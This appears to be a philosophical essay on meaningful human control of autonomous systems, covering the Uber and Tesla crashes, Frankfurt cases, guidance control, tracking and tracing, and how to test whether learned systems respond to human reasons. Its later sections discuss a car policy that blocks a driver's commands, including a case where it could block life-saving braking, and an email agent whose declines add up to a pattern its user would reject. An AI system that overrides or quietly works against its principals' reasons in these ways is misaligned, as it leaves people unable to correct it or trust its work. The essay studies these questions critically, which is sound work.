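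Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people oversee an agent differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from being in the loop, where they approve each step, to being on the loop, where they intervene when something looks wrong. This may be the better use of limited attention. But many interruptions probably just redirect the work, so the figures do not show how often users prevented harm. The figures also come from the company that sells the agent.

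### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel and could have braked or steered at any time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous movements when predicting her path, so it did not work out in time that she was crossing in front of the car. Uber's engineers had not provided for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one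 second before braking in such cases, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The alarm therefore sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber relied on the driver to handle emergencies that the software could not. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

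The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its ineffective oversight of its drivers and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's own system was driving.

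Vigilance research makes it unsurprising that someone in this job stopped watching. The driver is still partly to blame, because looking at a phone is different from missing a hazard while trying to see it. Uber is also to blame, because it had good reason to expect that some driver would eventually look away, and it had removed several safeguards that might have helped.

### Who takes the blame

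Prosecutors decided in 2019 there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had only limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense. Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979.

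The Tempe crash fits the description only in part, because the driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. A case in which the driver was watching but had only one second's warning would fit better. An override makes such blame easy to assign, because others can say that a person with a brake pedal should have pressed it, whether or not anyone could have done so in time.

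Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that official rules can have a similar effect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for a human to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. If so, the policies fail to protect the public, and they also legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the official who checks each result. They also let the agency and the vendor shift responsibility for errors onto that official.

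Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification. This proposal leaves open whether some systems need an override. His critique applies to a rule that accepts a human checker as sufficient, but not to one that requires a working override and proof that people can use it.

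### From poor overrides to no override

Supervisors miss hazards, react too late and go along with errors. These failures support the common view that a nominal ability to intervene is not enough for control, but they do not show that control is possible without an effective ability to intervene.

Someone who holds the constitutive claim can accept all the figures above and reply that these supervisors lacked control because they could not have intervened when it mattered. The figures are also consistent with the instrumental claim, since some of the drivers Wang and Zhou recorded probably prevented a crash.

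The findings nonetheless make the constitutive claim harder to hold. If people's effective capacity to intervene is as fragile as these studies suggest, the claim implies that the people who supervise many systems already in use often don't control them. Its defenders then have to accept that nobody controls these systems at such times, or find someone else who could have stopped them.

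## Responsibility without alternatives: Frankfurt cases and guidance control

The constitutive claim owes some of its appeal to the common idea that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this principle with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" and "I couldn't help it". Anyone who accepts the principle will find it natural to add that nobody controls, or can answer for, a machine that nobody can stop. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their theory of meaningful human control on the work of philosophers who reject the principle.

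### Frankfurt's case

John Locke imagined a man who gladly stays in a room although the door is locked. In Philosophy Talk's *Did I Cheat?*, John Martin Fischer points out that the lock plays no role in the man's reasoning or decision. But the man could still have decided to leave and tried the door, so he had some choice.

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) tried to remove this choice as well. Black wants Jones to do something, such as killing Smith, but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide and watches for a sign of what he will choose, such as a facial twitch that always comes before one decision and never before the other. If the sign shows that Jones is going to spare Smith, Black will manipulate Jones's brain so that he decides to kill Smith and does so. In fact, Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, and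 Black does nothing.

Frankfurt argues that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black made it impossible for Jones to do otherwise, but this does not help explain why Jones killed Smith, because without Black everything would have happened in the same way and for the same reasons. Frankfurt would therefore excuse people only if they acted *only because* they could not have done otherwise. This excuses someone who panics and gives in to a terrible threat, but not someone who had already decided on the same act and carries out that decision without regard to the threat.

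### Two kinds of control

In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) distinguishes two kinds of control. A driver wants to turn right, so he signals, turns the wheel and carefully steers the car that way. He has guidance control insofar as he actually guides the car, and regulative control insofar as he has the power to guide it somewhere else. Drivers usually have both, so the difference is easy to overlook.

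Fischer and Mark Ravizza separate guidance control from regulative control in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. In their example, a learner is driving a car with dual controls and turns right because she wants to. The instructor lets her, but if she had shown any inclination to go another way, he would have used his own controls to make the car turn right. She guides the car to the right but could not have made it go anywhere else, so she has guidance control without regulative control. Fischer (1999) describes this in *Responsibility and Self-Expression* as being in control of what the car does without having control over it. He holds that guidance control is all the control that moral responsibility requires.

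The learner's car can be stopped, because the instructor has an override. But the example does not depend on the instructor. Frankfurt remarks that a machine programmed to do what Black does could replace Black, and so could natural forces. If a computer operated the second set of controls and would turn the car right whenever the learner did not, nobody could send it left, yet the learner would steer exactly as before.

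### Reasons-responsiveness and ownership

Fischer and Ravizza call the process that leads to an action its mechanism. On their account, a person has guidance control over the action if this mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive and is the person's own.

A reasons-responsive mechanism can recognise reasons and act on them. Fischer and Ravizza require moderate reasons-responsiveness, which demands more of recognition than of action. The mechanism must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to others, but there need only be one possible situation in which it would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the requirement as a response to strong reasons in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, which is a safer standard for a weapon. They give the example of an agoraphobic who knows he ought to go out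 and help someone in the street, but whose phobia makes this extremely difficult. He recognises the reason, but his mechanism does not respond to it well enough.

Someone without alternatives can still respond to reasons. The test for responsiveness keeps the mechanism the same and changes the reasons. Suppose the road to the right had been flooded. Relying on her own eyesight and judgment, the learner would have steered left if the instructor had not interfered. The instructor would have overruled her, but then a different mechanism would have produced the turn. The test shows that her actual steering is disposed to respond to reasons. It does not imply that she could have made the car go left. Similarly, sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even though no water can reach it.

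The second condition, ownership, excludes people who act on a mechanism that someone else has planted in them, for example by brainwashing. To own a mechanism, a person must have taken responsibility for it. This means seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects, and having appropriate evidence for both views.

### The coasting car

In *The problem of action* (1978, reprinted 1988), Frankfurt seems to make the ability to intervene part of control after all. He asks what distinguishes what a person does from what merely happens to them. Most philosophers at the time looked for the answer in the causes of a movement. Frankfurt thought it mattered more whether the person guides the movement as it happens.

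He gives the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver may be satisfied with its speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he was prepared to intervene and "was in a position to do so more or less effectively". This comes close to a definition of effective intervention capacity. It also explains how the engineer with the working switch can control the chemical plant on a day when she only watches. If the car's brakes and steering had failed without the driver noticing, the journey might look the same, but on this account he would no longer be guiding the car.

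In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci argues that the two texts are incompatible. The case of Jones and Black works only if Jones would have killed Smith either way. But if Black took over his brain, Jones could not adjust or prevent what his body did, so by the standard of the coasting car he would not be acting. Black would be using him as a policeman uses a baton, and Black would be the killer. In that scenario, Jones was going to spare Smith and would not have killed him, which Di Nucci thinks should count as avoiding the killing. If so, Jones could have avoided killing Smith, and the case does not refute the principle.

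Di Nucci considers the reply that Black might intervene only briefly, like a passenger who grabs the wheel just long enough to take a certain exit. Jones would do the rest of the driving, so he would still be acting. Di Nucci answers that Jones would turn back as soon as he could, unless Black kept intervening, which would amount to taking over. This answer seems inadequate, because in Frankfurt's story Black changes what Jones decides, and someone who has decided on a murder may not want to turn back, whatever caused the decision.

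Even if Di Nucci is right and Jones could have avoided being the killer, he could not have prevented Smith's death, since Smith dies in both scenarios. Di Nucci's objection therefore does not refute Fischer's view that people can be responsible for consequences they could not have prevented. This may be the more important point for autonomous systems, because the debate about them is largely about what they do to people.

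The two texts are easier to reconcile once we specify what the coasting driver must be able to do. Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when adjustments would compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course, so the driver must be able to steer back if a gust of wind pushes the car towards the verge. Jones has a similar ability while Black is merely watching, because he can aim again if someone knocks his arm. The learner can also correct the car's path during the turn. Jones and the learner lack the power to bring about a different result, but it is not clear that the 1978 essay requires this power. Jones can therefore be guiding his own action in the actual scenario. This does not answer Di Nucci's objection, which concerns the scenario in which Black intervenes.

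Di Nucci notes that, on the view of guidance illustrated by the coasting car, Black seems to take part in the killing even when he does nothing, because he is able to step in. The driving instructor would likewise share in guiding the car by being ready to turn it.

### The transfer argument

An argument that transfers these ideas from people to machines has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaningful human control is the control that responsibility requires.
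2. Responsibility requires only guidance control.
3. Guidance control does not require alternatives.
4. Therefore, meaningful human control does not require intervention capacity.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt guidance control to actions that people carry out through machines, which provides much of the material for an argument that meaningful human control doesn't require the ability to intervene. But they present their two conditions, tracking and tracing, as necessary for meaningful human control, so someone could accept both and still add the ability to override the system as a third.

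The third premise is the easiest to defend. If the test for responsiveness concerns only a disposition of the actual mechanism, a person can pass it without having alternatives. But the conclusion does not follow directly, because lacking alternatives is not the same as lacking the capacity to intervene. The learner cannot send the car left, but she has her hands on the wheel and constantly corrects its path. The commander who has launched the munition can no longer correct its path. The dual-control car therefore shows that someone can have guidance control without the power to change a particular result, but it does not show that someone can have guidance control over a process they cannot affect while it is running. To reach the conclusion, a defender of the argument must count the munition's own corrections as part of the commander's guidance.

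### Does an alternative always remain?

The second premise depends heavily on Frankfurt cases, and Fischer himself calls every step of the argument from them highly contentious. He reports that some journals have stopped publishing articles on the subject.

One objection is that these cases never remove every alternative. In Fischer's version, Black has implanted a device in a voter's brain that will force him to vote for Gore if it detects the neural pattern that precedes a choice to vote for Bush. The voter chooses Gore on his own, but he could have shown the other pattern. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and considers it too slight to ground responsibility, because the pattern is involuntary and showing it would only have led to a forced vote. Fischer does not see how adding an alternative in which the voter does not act freely could make him responsible for what he actually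 does.

Other philosophers look for a more substantial alternative. Michael McKenna argues that the agent could at least have avoided being the author of the act. Keith Wyma recalls learning to ride a bicycle at four, while his father ran alongside with his hands resting lightly on him. Wyma could not have fallen, but he could have wobbled enough that his father had to steady him. Because he did not, he thinks the success was his own. Fischer replies that an agent in a Frankfurt case would escape responsibility only by accident. That seems right about the voter, who does not know about the device and could not choose to set it off.

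Vihvelin (2000), in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, rejects Frankfurt's argument even though she believes that responsibility is compatible with determinism. She denies that his stories should persuade anyone who starts out believing the principle.

This dispute matters less for autonomous systems than one might expect, because the commander could have decided not to launch the munition, which is much more than a flicker of freedom. So the commander can be responsible for the launch and its foreseeable effects even if the principle of alternative possibilities is true. The principle requires an alternative to the action, but not one that remains available until the last effect has occurred.

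Responsibility for failing to stop the munition is a different matter. Fischer describes John, who sees a child struggling in the sea and cannot be bothered to help. Unknown to John, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He may be to blame for not trying, but he is not responsible for failing to save the child. Alison McIntyre describes a ranger who is too lazy to start a backfire against an approaching forest fire. In one version, the ranger's matches are lying in a puddle and the fuel tank is empty, so trying would have failed. In another, the matches are dry and the tank has fuel, but a neurologist would have intervened if the ranger had seriously considered starting a backfire. McIntyre thinks the ranger is responsible for failing to stop the fire only in the second version, where deciding and trying would have worked. Fischer believes he can explain this difference without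 making alternatives a condition of responsibility.

A supervisor's failure to stop a machine is also an omission, and a disconnected switch is like the wet matches because deciding to act and trying would achieve nothing. So the commander is not responsible for failing to recall the munition when the hospital ship appears, though the launch may still have been reckless. The commander's earlier free decision does not restore control at this point.

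### The deployer and the machine

Unlike the learner, who is steering while the car turns, the commander may be asleep when the munition strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this difficulty by extending the idea of a mechanism, which Fischer and Ravizza mainly apply to processes within one person's mind. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that the mind extends into the tools people use. If so, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which a human acts, and the munition's corrections could count as part of the commander's guidance.

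Fischer's voting case offers some support for this. Suppose the device had detected the wrong pattern and forced the vote while Black was asleep. Black would be responsible for the vote, even though he could not have stopped the device. People can therefore be responsible for what a machine does without steering it at the time. It is less clear whether Black was also in control while he slept, and the coasting car suggests that he was not.

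Another objection is that the machine's mechanism is not the human's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin, knows that the coin is random, and cannot blame it for the result. So people can seemingly take responsibility for a process outside their own heads. According to *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018), Fischer and Ravizza think that people take responsibility for kinds of process. If that applies to machines, the commander would not have to approve each of the munition's corrections.

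But the coin also shows the limits of this reply, because it does not respond to reasons at all, and owning a process does not make it responsive. Unlike a coin, whose possible behaviour everyone knows, a learning system may come to behave in ways its user had no reason to expect, as Matthias's lift did. The user's acceptance of responsibility then no longer rests on good evidence, and the system may even have changed so much that it is no longer the kind of process the user accepted.

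The hospital ship case tests the first condition. If the munition can recognise the ship and turn away, the mechanism made up of commander and munition still responds to a strong moral reason. If it cannot, the commander's judgment no longer affects what happens and nothing in the munition takes its place, so guidance control fails by its own standard. An override might fix this by letting the commander's judgment affect the munition again. So even someone who accepts the transfer argument may find that a particular machine needs an override, but the need would be instrumental, because a munition with better recognition could do without one.

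### Control for purposes other than responsibility

The first premise must mean that meaningful human control is only the control that responsibility requires. If it also serves safety, dignity or legitimate authority, guidance control might be enough for responsibility but not for those other purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support a close connection between control and responsibility by citing a principle from Article 36, that humans should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and "thus morally responsible for" them. This principle makes responsibility a consequence of control, but it does not show that control has no other purpose.

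A person can also be responsible for something without controlling it, as the sender of the angry letter is once it is in the post. Comparison with the coasting car suggests that the sender lacks control because, unlike the driver, the sender can no longer correct the letter's course.

A defender of the transfer argument can reply that "meaningful" control means the kind that makes people responsible. Fischer's changing use of "control" shows that this definition is partly a matter of choice. In his 1982 article *Responsibility and Control*, he agreed with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require control. He later said that it does, but only guidance control. One could likewise say that the commander has guidance control over the munition, or that the commander is responsible for it without controlling it.

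The first description preserves the premise but weakens the conclusion to the claim that someone can be responsible for what an autonomous system does without being able to stop it. People who want an override because it might save the hospital ship can accept this claim and still insist on one.

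## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a theory of control that engineers could design for. They turned the two conditions of guidance control into requirements for a whole arrangement of people and machines. Reasons-responsiveness became "tracking" and ownership of the mechanism became "tracing", and neither requirement explicitly includes an ability to stop the machine.

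### From knowledge to tracking

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the idea of tracking in 1981 to explain what knowledge is. A belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win against Nadal. While the viewer is in the kitchen, it starts to rain, and the BBC switches to last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, turns off the television and concludes that Federer is the champion. This year's match then resumes and Federer wins, so the viewer's belief is true, but only by luck.

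For a person to know something, Nozick requires that it is true, that the person believes it, and that two conditionals hold:

- If it were false, the person would not believe it.
- If it were true, the person would believe it.

The viewer fails the first condition, since he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. The conditionals are about what would happen in other situations, unlike the "if" of elementary logic, under which "if Federer lost, the viewer knows that he lost" is true merely because Federer did not lose.

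The same test applies to instruments. Suppose a soldier relies on a system that reports whether there are children at a target. The system tracks this fact if it would report children whenever they were there and would not report them otherwise. A long run of correct reports is some evidence that the system tracks the fact, but does not guarantee it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolf pictures had snow and the husky pictures did not, so the program would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

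Ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of wolf and husky pictures, and that 95% of the wolf pictures show snow but none of the husky pictures do. A program that labels every picture with snow a wolf and every other picture a husky gets 97.5% of them right. A larger test with pictures from the same collection would give about the same score, because it would also contain no huskies in snow, which the program would always get wrong.

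The commander's munition could have the same defect. If the commander tested it in waters used only by warships, it could pass every test by attacking any large metal hull. It would then sink the hospital ship for the same reason it sank the warships.

### Facts and human reasons

The condition requires the system to track the moral reasons of the people who use it, as well as the facts. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the commander could in principle lawfully attack. This changes the commander's reasons, and the system's behaviour should change with them.

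A system can fail to respond to the commander's reasons or to the facts that make those reasons apply. For example, a munition might correctly identify a hospital ship and attack it anyway because nobody made hospital ships an exception. That munition needs better instructions. If it were instead built to spare hospital ships but mistook this one for a troop carrier, it would need better recognition.

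Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a system to track human reasons perfectly. Probabilistic programs can track them, and people may have to set a threshold for how reliably they must do so. The threshold depends on the setting. A robot in a hospital, for example, should probably respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop.

For a system to be under meaningful human control, the reasons it tracks must be human, but they can be those of its designers or of legislators rather than its operator. An automated car that will not exceed the speed limit may frustrate its driver while responding to the reasons of the people who made the traffic laws. This differs greatly from supervisory control, in which the same person instructs and watches the machine.

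The condition also allows for control by someone with bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They hold that the weapon satisfies both tracking, because it does what she wants, and tracing, because she is plainly culpable.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, which requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that are *relevant in the circumstances*. The safety of civilians is surely relevant when someone launches a weapon near them. If "relevant" means whatever the person in charge cares about, the commander has control, but the condition is easy to meet. If it means what ought to matter, her weapon fails the condition, and people who disagree about morality will also disagree about whether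 a system is under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such disagreements can arise. The second reading seems closer to what most people want from *meaningful* control, but the first better explains why the commander is to blame.

### Tracing

People can be responsible for something they were unable to control when it happened. A drunk driver who causes an accident may have been incapable of driving safely, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. His responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility for the accident would trace back to that person instead.

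Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with many people and machines. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from a collision. Pilots can override these systems but normally defer to them in split-second emergencies. A pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and then cannot prevent a collision, he may be responsible because of that neglect. If he did what he could, the responsibility may lie with the designers or with others whose work he had to rely on. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

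The tracing condition requires that at least one human who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, two things:

- what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- that other people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

The same person must be able to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know exactly how limited it is but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimates what the weapon can do. Together they have the required understanding, but no one person has all of it, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

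Tracing is meant to ensure that some human is "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes, not only to identify someone to blame. That human could be a person with a stop button, a commander who can refuse to launch, or an engineer who can delay a release. Tracing therefore requires someone who can act to prevent the harm, but it doesn't specify when they must be able to act.

### Control at a distance

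Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address intervention most directly when they discuss Roorda's claim that proper military planning can preserve control. They agree with him that a person can be in control without directly controlling something "from a position that is contiguous in space and time" with its effects. A person can still be in control in the morally relevant sense even when technology separates them from the effects of their actions.

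Someone can deny that control requires constant steering from nearby and still think that it requires the ability to intervene. An operator on another continent can intervene if he can abort an attack by radio. A driver whose car is coasting is not directly controlling it at that moment, but he is ready to do so.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also did not think that the weapons of their time were under meaningful human control without supervision. They judged that existing robots probably could not track the reasoning that the laws of war require, such as judging whether an attack is proportionate, or adjust to enough of the morally relevant facts on a battlefield. A robot that started attacks by itself in an unstructured environment would therefore fail the tracking condition.

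They also doubted that commanders could satisfy the tracing condition. Citing Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, how well its operators are trained, and whether the staff could deactivate it immediately if necessary. They found it unsafe to assume that commanders could assess all this just because official procedures required it. The list treats an override as something a commander must consider and may need on a given mission.

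They leave open that future weapons could meet both conditions, if technology and institutions improve and people use the weapons only for suitable operations. Since the conditions are only necessary, meeting them would not settle whether such a weapon also needs an override.

Some recent writers still define control by the ability to intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) broadly defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in its actions. The paper calls it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet this requirement, and proposes speaking of command instead. The paradox depends on this definition. If control consists in tracking and tracing, a machine that acts by itself can be under more human control than one that needs constant correction.

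### Proximal and distal reasons

The tracking condition does not specify which reasons a system should respond to when a person has several. Baum and colleagues take up an answer from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who place reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. Proximal reasons, such as a driver's intention to brake now, are narrow and close to the action. Distal reasons are broader and further from it. The plan to get home safely is more distal, and moral values and traffic laws are more distal still.

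A reason's place on the scale depends on both time and complexity. A plan to drive home comes before the individual turns and can be broken down into them, whereas an intention to turn left can hardly be broken down any further. For time, only the relative order matters, so if a vehicle on Mars responds to the intention of someone on Earth to steer around a crater, that intention is still proximal even though the signal takes many minutes to arrive.

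Drivers typically supply most of the proximal reasons, while governments supply distal ones through laws. Someone may also have a distal reason without any proximal ones. A train passenger plans to be in a certain city by noon but does not decide when the train brakes, and could not make it brake in the ordinary way. The train still serves the passenger's plan, so a machine can respond to people's reasons even when they cannot steer it, though few would say that the passenger controls the train.

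Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple algorithm for a highly automated car:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

Suppose a driver presses the accelerator on an empty road, well below the speed limit. This conflicts with no more distal reason, so the car speeds up. If a cyclist is just ahead, speeding up conflicts with the driver's plan to get home without hurting anyone, so the first rule prevents it. The second rule leaves the driver as much say as possible. Without it, a car could ignore the driver's choice of lane whenever several lanes were compatible with some general goal.

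The two rules are one possible policy, and others could give more weight to the driver's freedom. Under this policy, the driver can override the car only when doing so would not defeat something more important. The car will therefore sometimes refuse a command, as in the story of a man who wants to drive past an accident.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

In 2016 a Tesla Model S in "Autopilot" mode drove into a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the system had mistaken the large white vehicle for part of the sky. Tesla argued in its defence that the driver had to supervise the car and be ready to take over at any time, and that the car had warned him several times to put his hands back on the wheel.

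The car was very responsive to the driver's proximal reasons. If he had meant to brake or steer, the pedals and the wheel would have worked, and braking in time would have avoided the crash. By the standard of supervisory control, he had at least a nominal capacity to intervene, and perhaps an effective one.

But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car served this distal reason badly. It did not respond adequately to the signs that he was in no state to take over, and it later failed to detect the lorry. Once he had ignored its warnings, it could have slowed gradually and stopped in the emergency lane. The first rule of the algorithm would have required something like this, because his wish to leave the driving to the car conflicted with his plan to survive the journey.

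Tracing may have failed too. The driver had formally accepted responsibility, but he may have misjudged what the car could do and how quickly he could take over, and the name "Autopilot" would have made that mistake more likely. If the manufacturer knew these limits better and left the responsibility to him, then understanding and responsibility lay with different parties, as they did with the programmers and the commander.

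Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control, and that more human intervention does not always do so. The crash supports this, because a car that recognised lorries, or detected when its driver had stopped supervising it, would have responded better to his reasons without giving him any new way to intervene.

The crash does not show that the car didn't need pedals, because the improved car would have both better tracking and an override. To show that an override is dispensable, one would need a car that tracks its driver's reasons just as well without one. An override can reduce control when using it defeats the driver's own plan, for example when a startled driver wrenches the wheel and leaves the road. Such cases certainly happen, but they have to be weighed against those in which the driver is right to intervene.

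The crash also shows that the algorithm's first rule can be dangerous when the car misreads the road. Suppose the driver had looked up and braked hard while the car still classified the lorry as sky. The car would have detected no obstacle ahead, and with traffic behind, it might have classified sudden braking as conflicting with his plan to arrive safely. By applying the first rule, it could then have blocked the command that would have saved him.

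Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can fairly reply that the "system" in their theory includes people, roads and institutions as well as the device, so the device need not detect every conflict by itself. But control may then depend on the driver again. If the device cannot detect the lorry, somebody or something else in the system must, and in 2016 the driver was the obvious candidate.

### Four properties, and whether they bring intervention back

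Cavalcante Siebert, van den Hoven and colleagues tried to make the tracking and tracing conditions usable for engineers by identifying four properties that would help to achieve them. They illustrated the properties with an automated car and with a hiring program that scores recorded job interviews by the candidates' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice.

- The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays within it. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather for which they have designed a car. The moral version adds what the system ought to do to what it can do. A hammer can serve as a weapon, for example, but it should not.
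- Humans and AI agents have compatible representations of each other and of the situation. Without them, the driver may believe that the car is in control while the car's software is set to leave control to the driver. In hiring, everyone involved needs a shared idea of what counts as competence.
- The relevant humans and AI agents have enough ability and authority to control the system for humans to act on their responsibility.
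- There are explicit links between what the AI agents do and what humans did who were aware of their responsibility. People who make morally important decisions should know that they are doing so, and others should be able to find those decisions afterwards, which requires records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

The third property bears most directly on intervention. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering that can be written as

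responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability, which includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver who has lost track of the traffic has the authority to take over but not the ability. The same may be true of a manager who approves a list of recommended candidates without assessing any of them. These limits protect such people from blame for something they could not have prevented.

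The ordering alone does not require an override. The train passenger satisfies it because he has no authority over the train and no responsibility for how it runs. The commander satisfies it for the launch, which she had the ability and authority to decide on. If nobody can recall the munition, the ordering implies only that nobody should be responsible for failing to recall it.

But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for more than the ordering. They want the relevant humans to be able to influence the AI system "throughout its operation" and bring it back if it leaves its moral domain, and to have a reasonable mechanism for overruling it, whether by correcting its behaviour, setting new goals or delegating parts of the task. They hold that a system which completely lacks any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. A munition that nobody can influence after launch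 therefore does not meet their standard, however well it tracks the commander's reasons.

Intervention has therefore returned to the theory, but its role is less clear. The four properties came from a search for ways to achieve tracking and tracing, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call them necessary "from a design perspective". This suggests an instrumental claim. They do not argue that a system which tracked and traced perfectly without an override would still be out of control, as the constitutive claim would require.

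The property also covers more than a driver's ability to brake. The relevant humans include engineers and managers, and setting new goals counts as one way to overrule the system. A hiring manager who notices halfway through the interviews that the program is rejecting good candidates could satisfy the property by changing the passing score, without stopping any interview. With a weapon that can do harm in seconds, new goals would come too late, and only a fast abort would help.

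### Checking whether a learned system tracks

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", and later writers have kept this requirement. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) asks that the system capture human moral reasons across contexts and that people be able to verify the results. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the theory to scientists who rely on machine learning, goes further and treats a system as not tracking human reasons if nobody can establish that it does.

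Oddly, this implies that if engineers test only one of two identical munitions, only that one counts as tracking the commander's reasons, even though both would turn away from a hospital ship. It may be better to say that both track those reasons, but that a commander with no evidence of this is not in a position to understand what the weapon can do. The demand for evidence would then be part of tracing. On either view, the untested munition is not under meaningful human control.

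The definition of tracking suggests how to gather such evidence. A tester changes one relevant reason or fact, leaves everything else the same and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. The tester then changes something irrelevant and checks that the behaviour stays the same. Either test would catch a program that responds to snow when it should respond to the animal. The program's answer would stay the same if a husky replaced the wolf in the same snowy scene, and would change if only the snow were removed.

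Baum and colleagues describe an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. One could test whether the agent stops forwarding a manuscript once it is marked confidential, and then whether changing only the layout of the request affects what it does. Engineers can sometimes tell what a conventional program will do by reading its code, but with a learned program they depend much more on such trials.

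Testing how a munition responds to rare cases takes many trials. If it turns away from the hospital ship in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a munition with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Even this estimate applies only to conditions like those of the trials, so trials held only in sunshine provide little evidence of how the munition would respond to a hospital ship in fog.

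Tests may also make the relevant reasons too easy to find. Baum and colleagues cite work by Kilov and others showing that language models do well on ready-made ethical cases but struggle to pick out the morally relevant features when they are buried in irrelevant detail. An agent that correctly answers a short question about confidentiality might therefore miss the same issue in a long chain of emails. Passing short test cases is only weak evidence that an agent tracks the relevant reasons in ordinary work.

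Distal reasons pose a further difficulty because an agent can fail to track them without making any single bad decision. In the same example, the agent declines each meeting for a good reason, either because the slot is taken or because the topic is peripheral. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who wanted supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader regards mentoring as a central part of her job and would object if she saw the pattern, but a tester who checked the refusals one at a time would approve them all.

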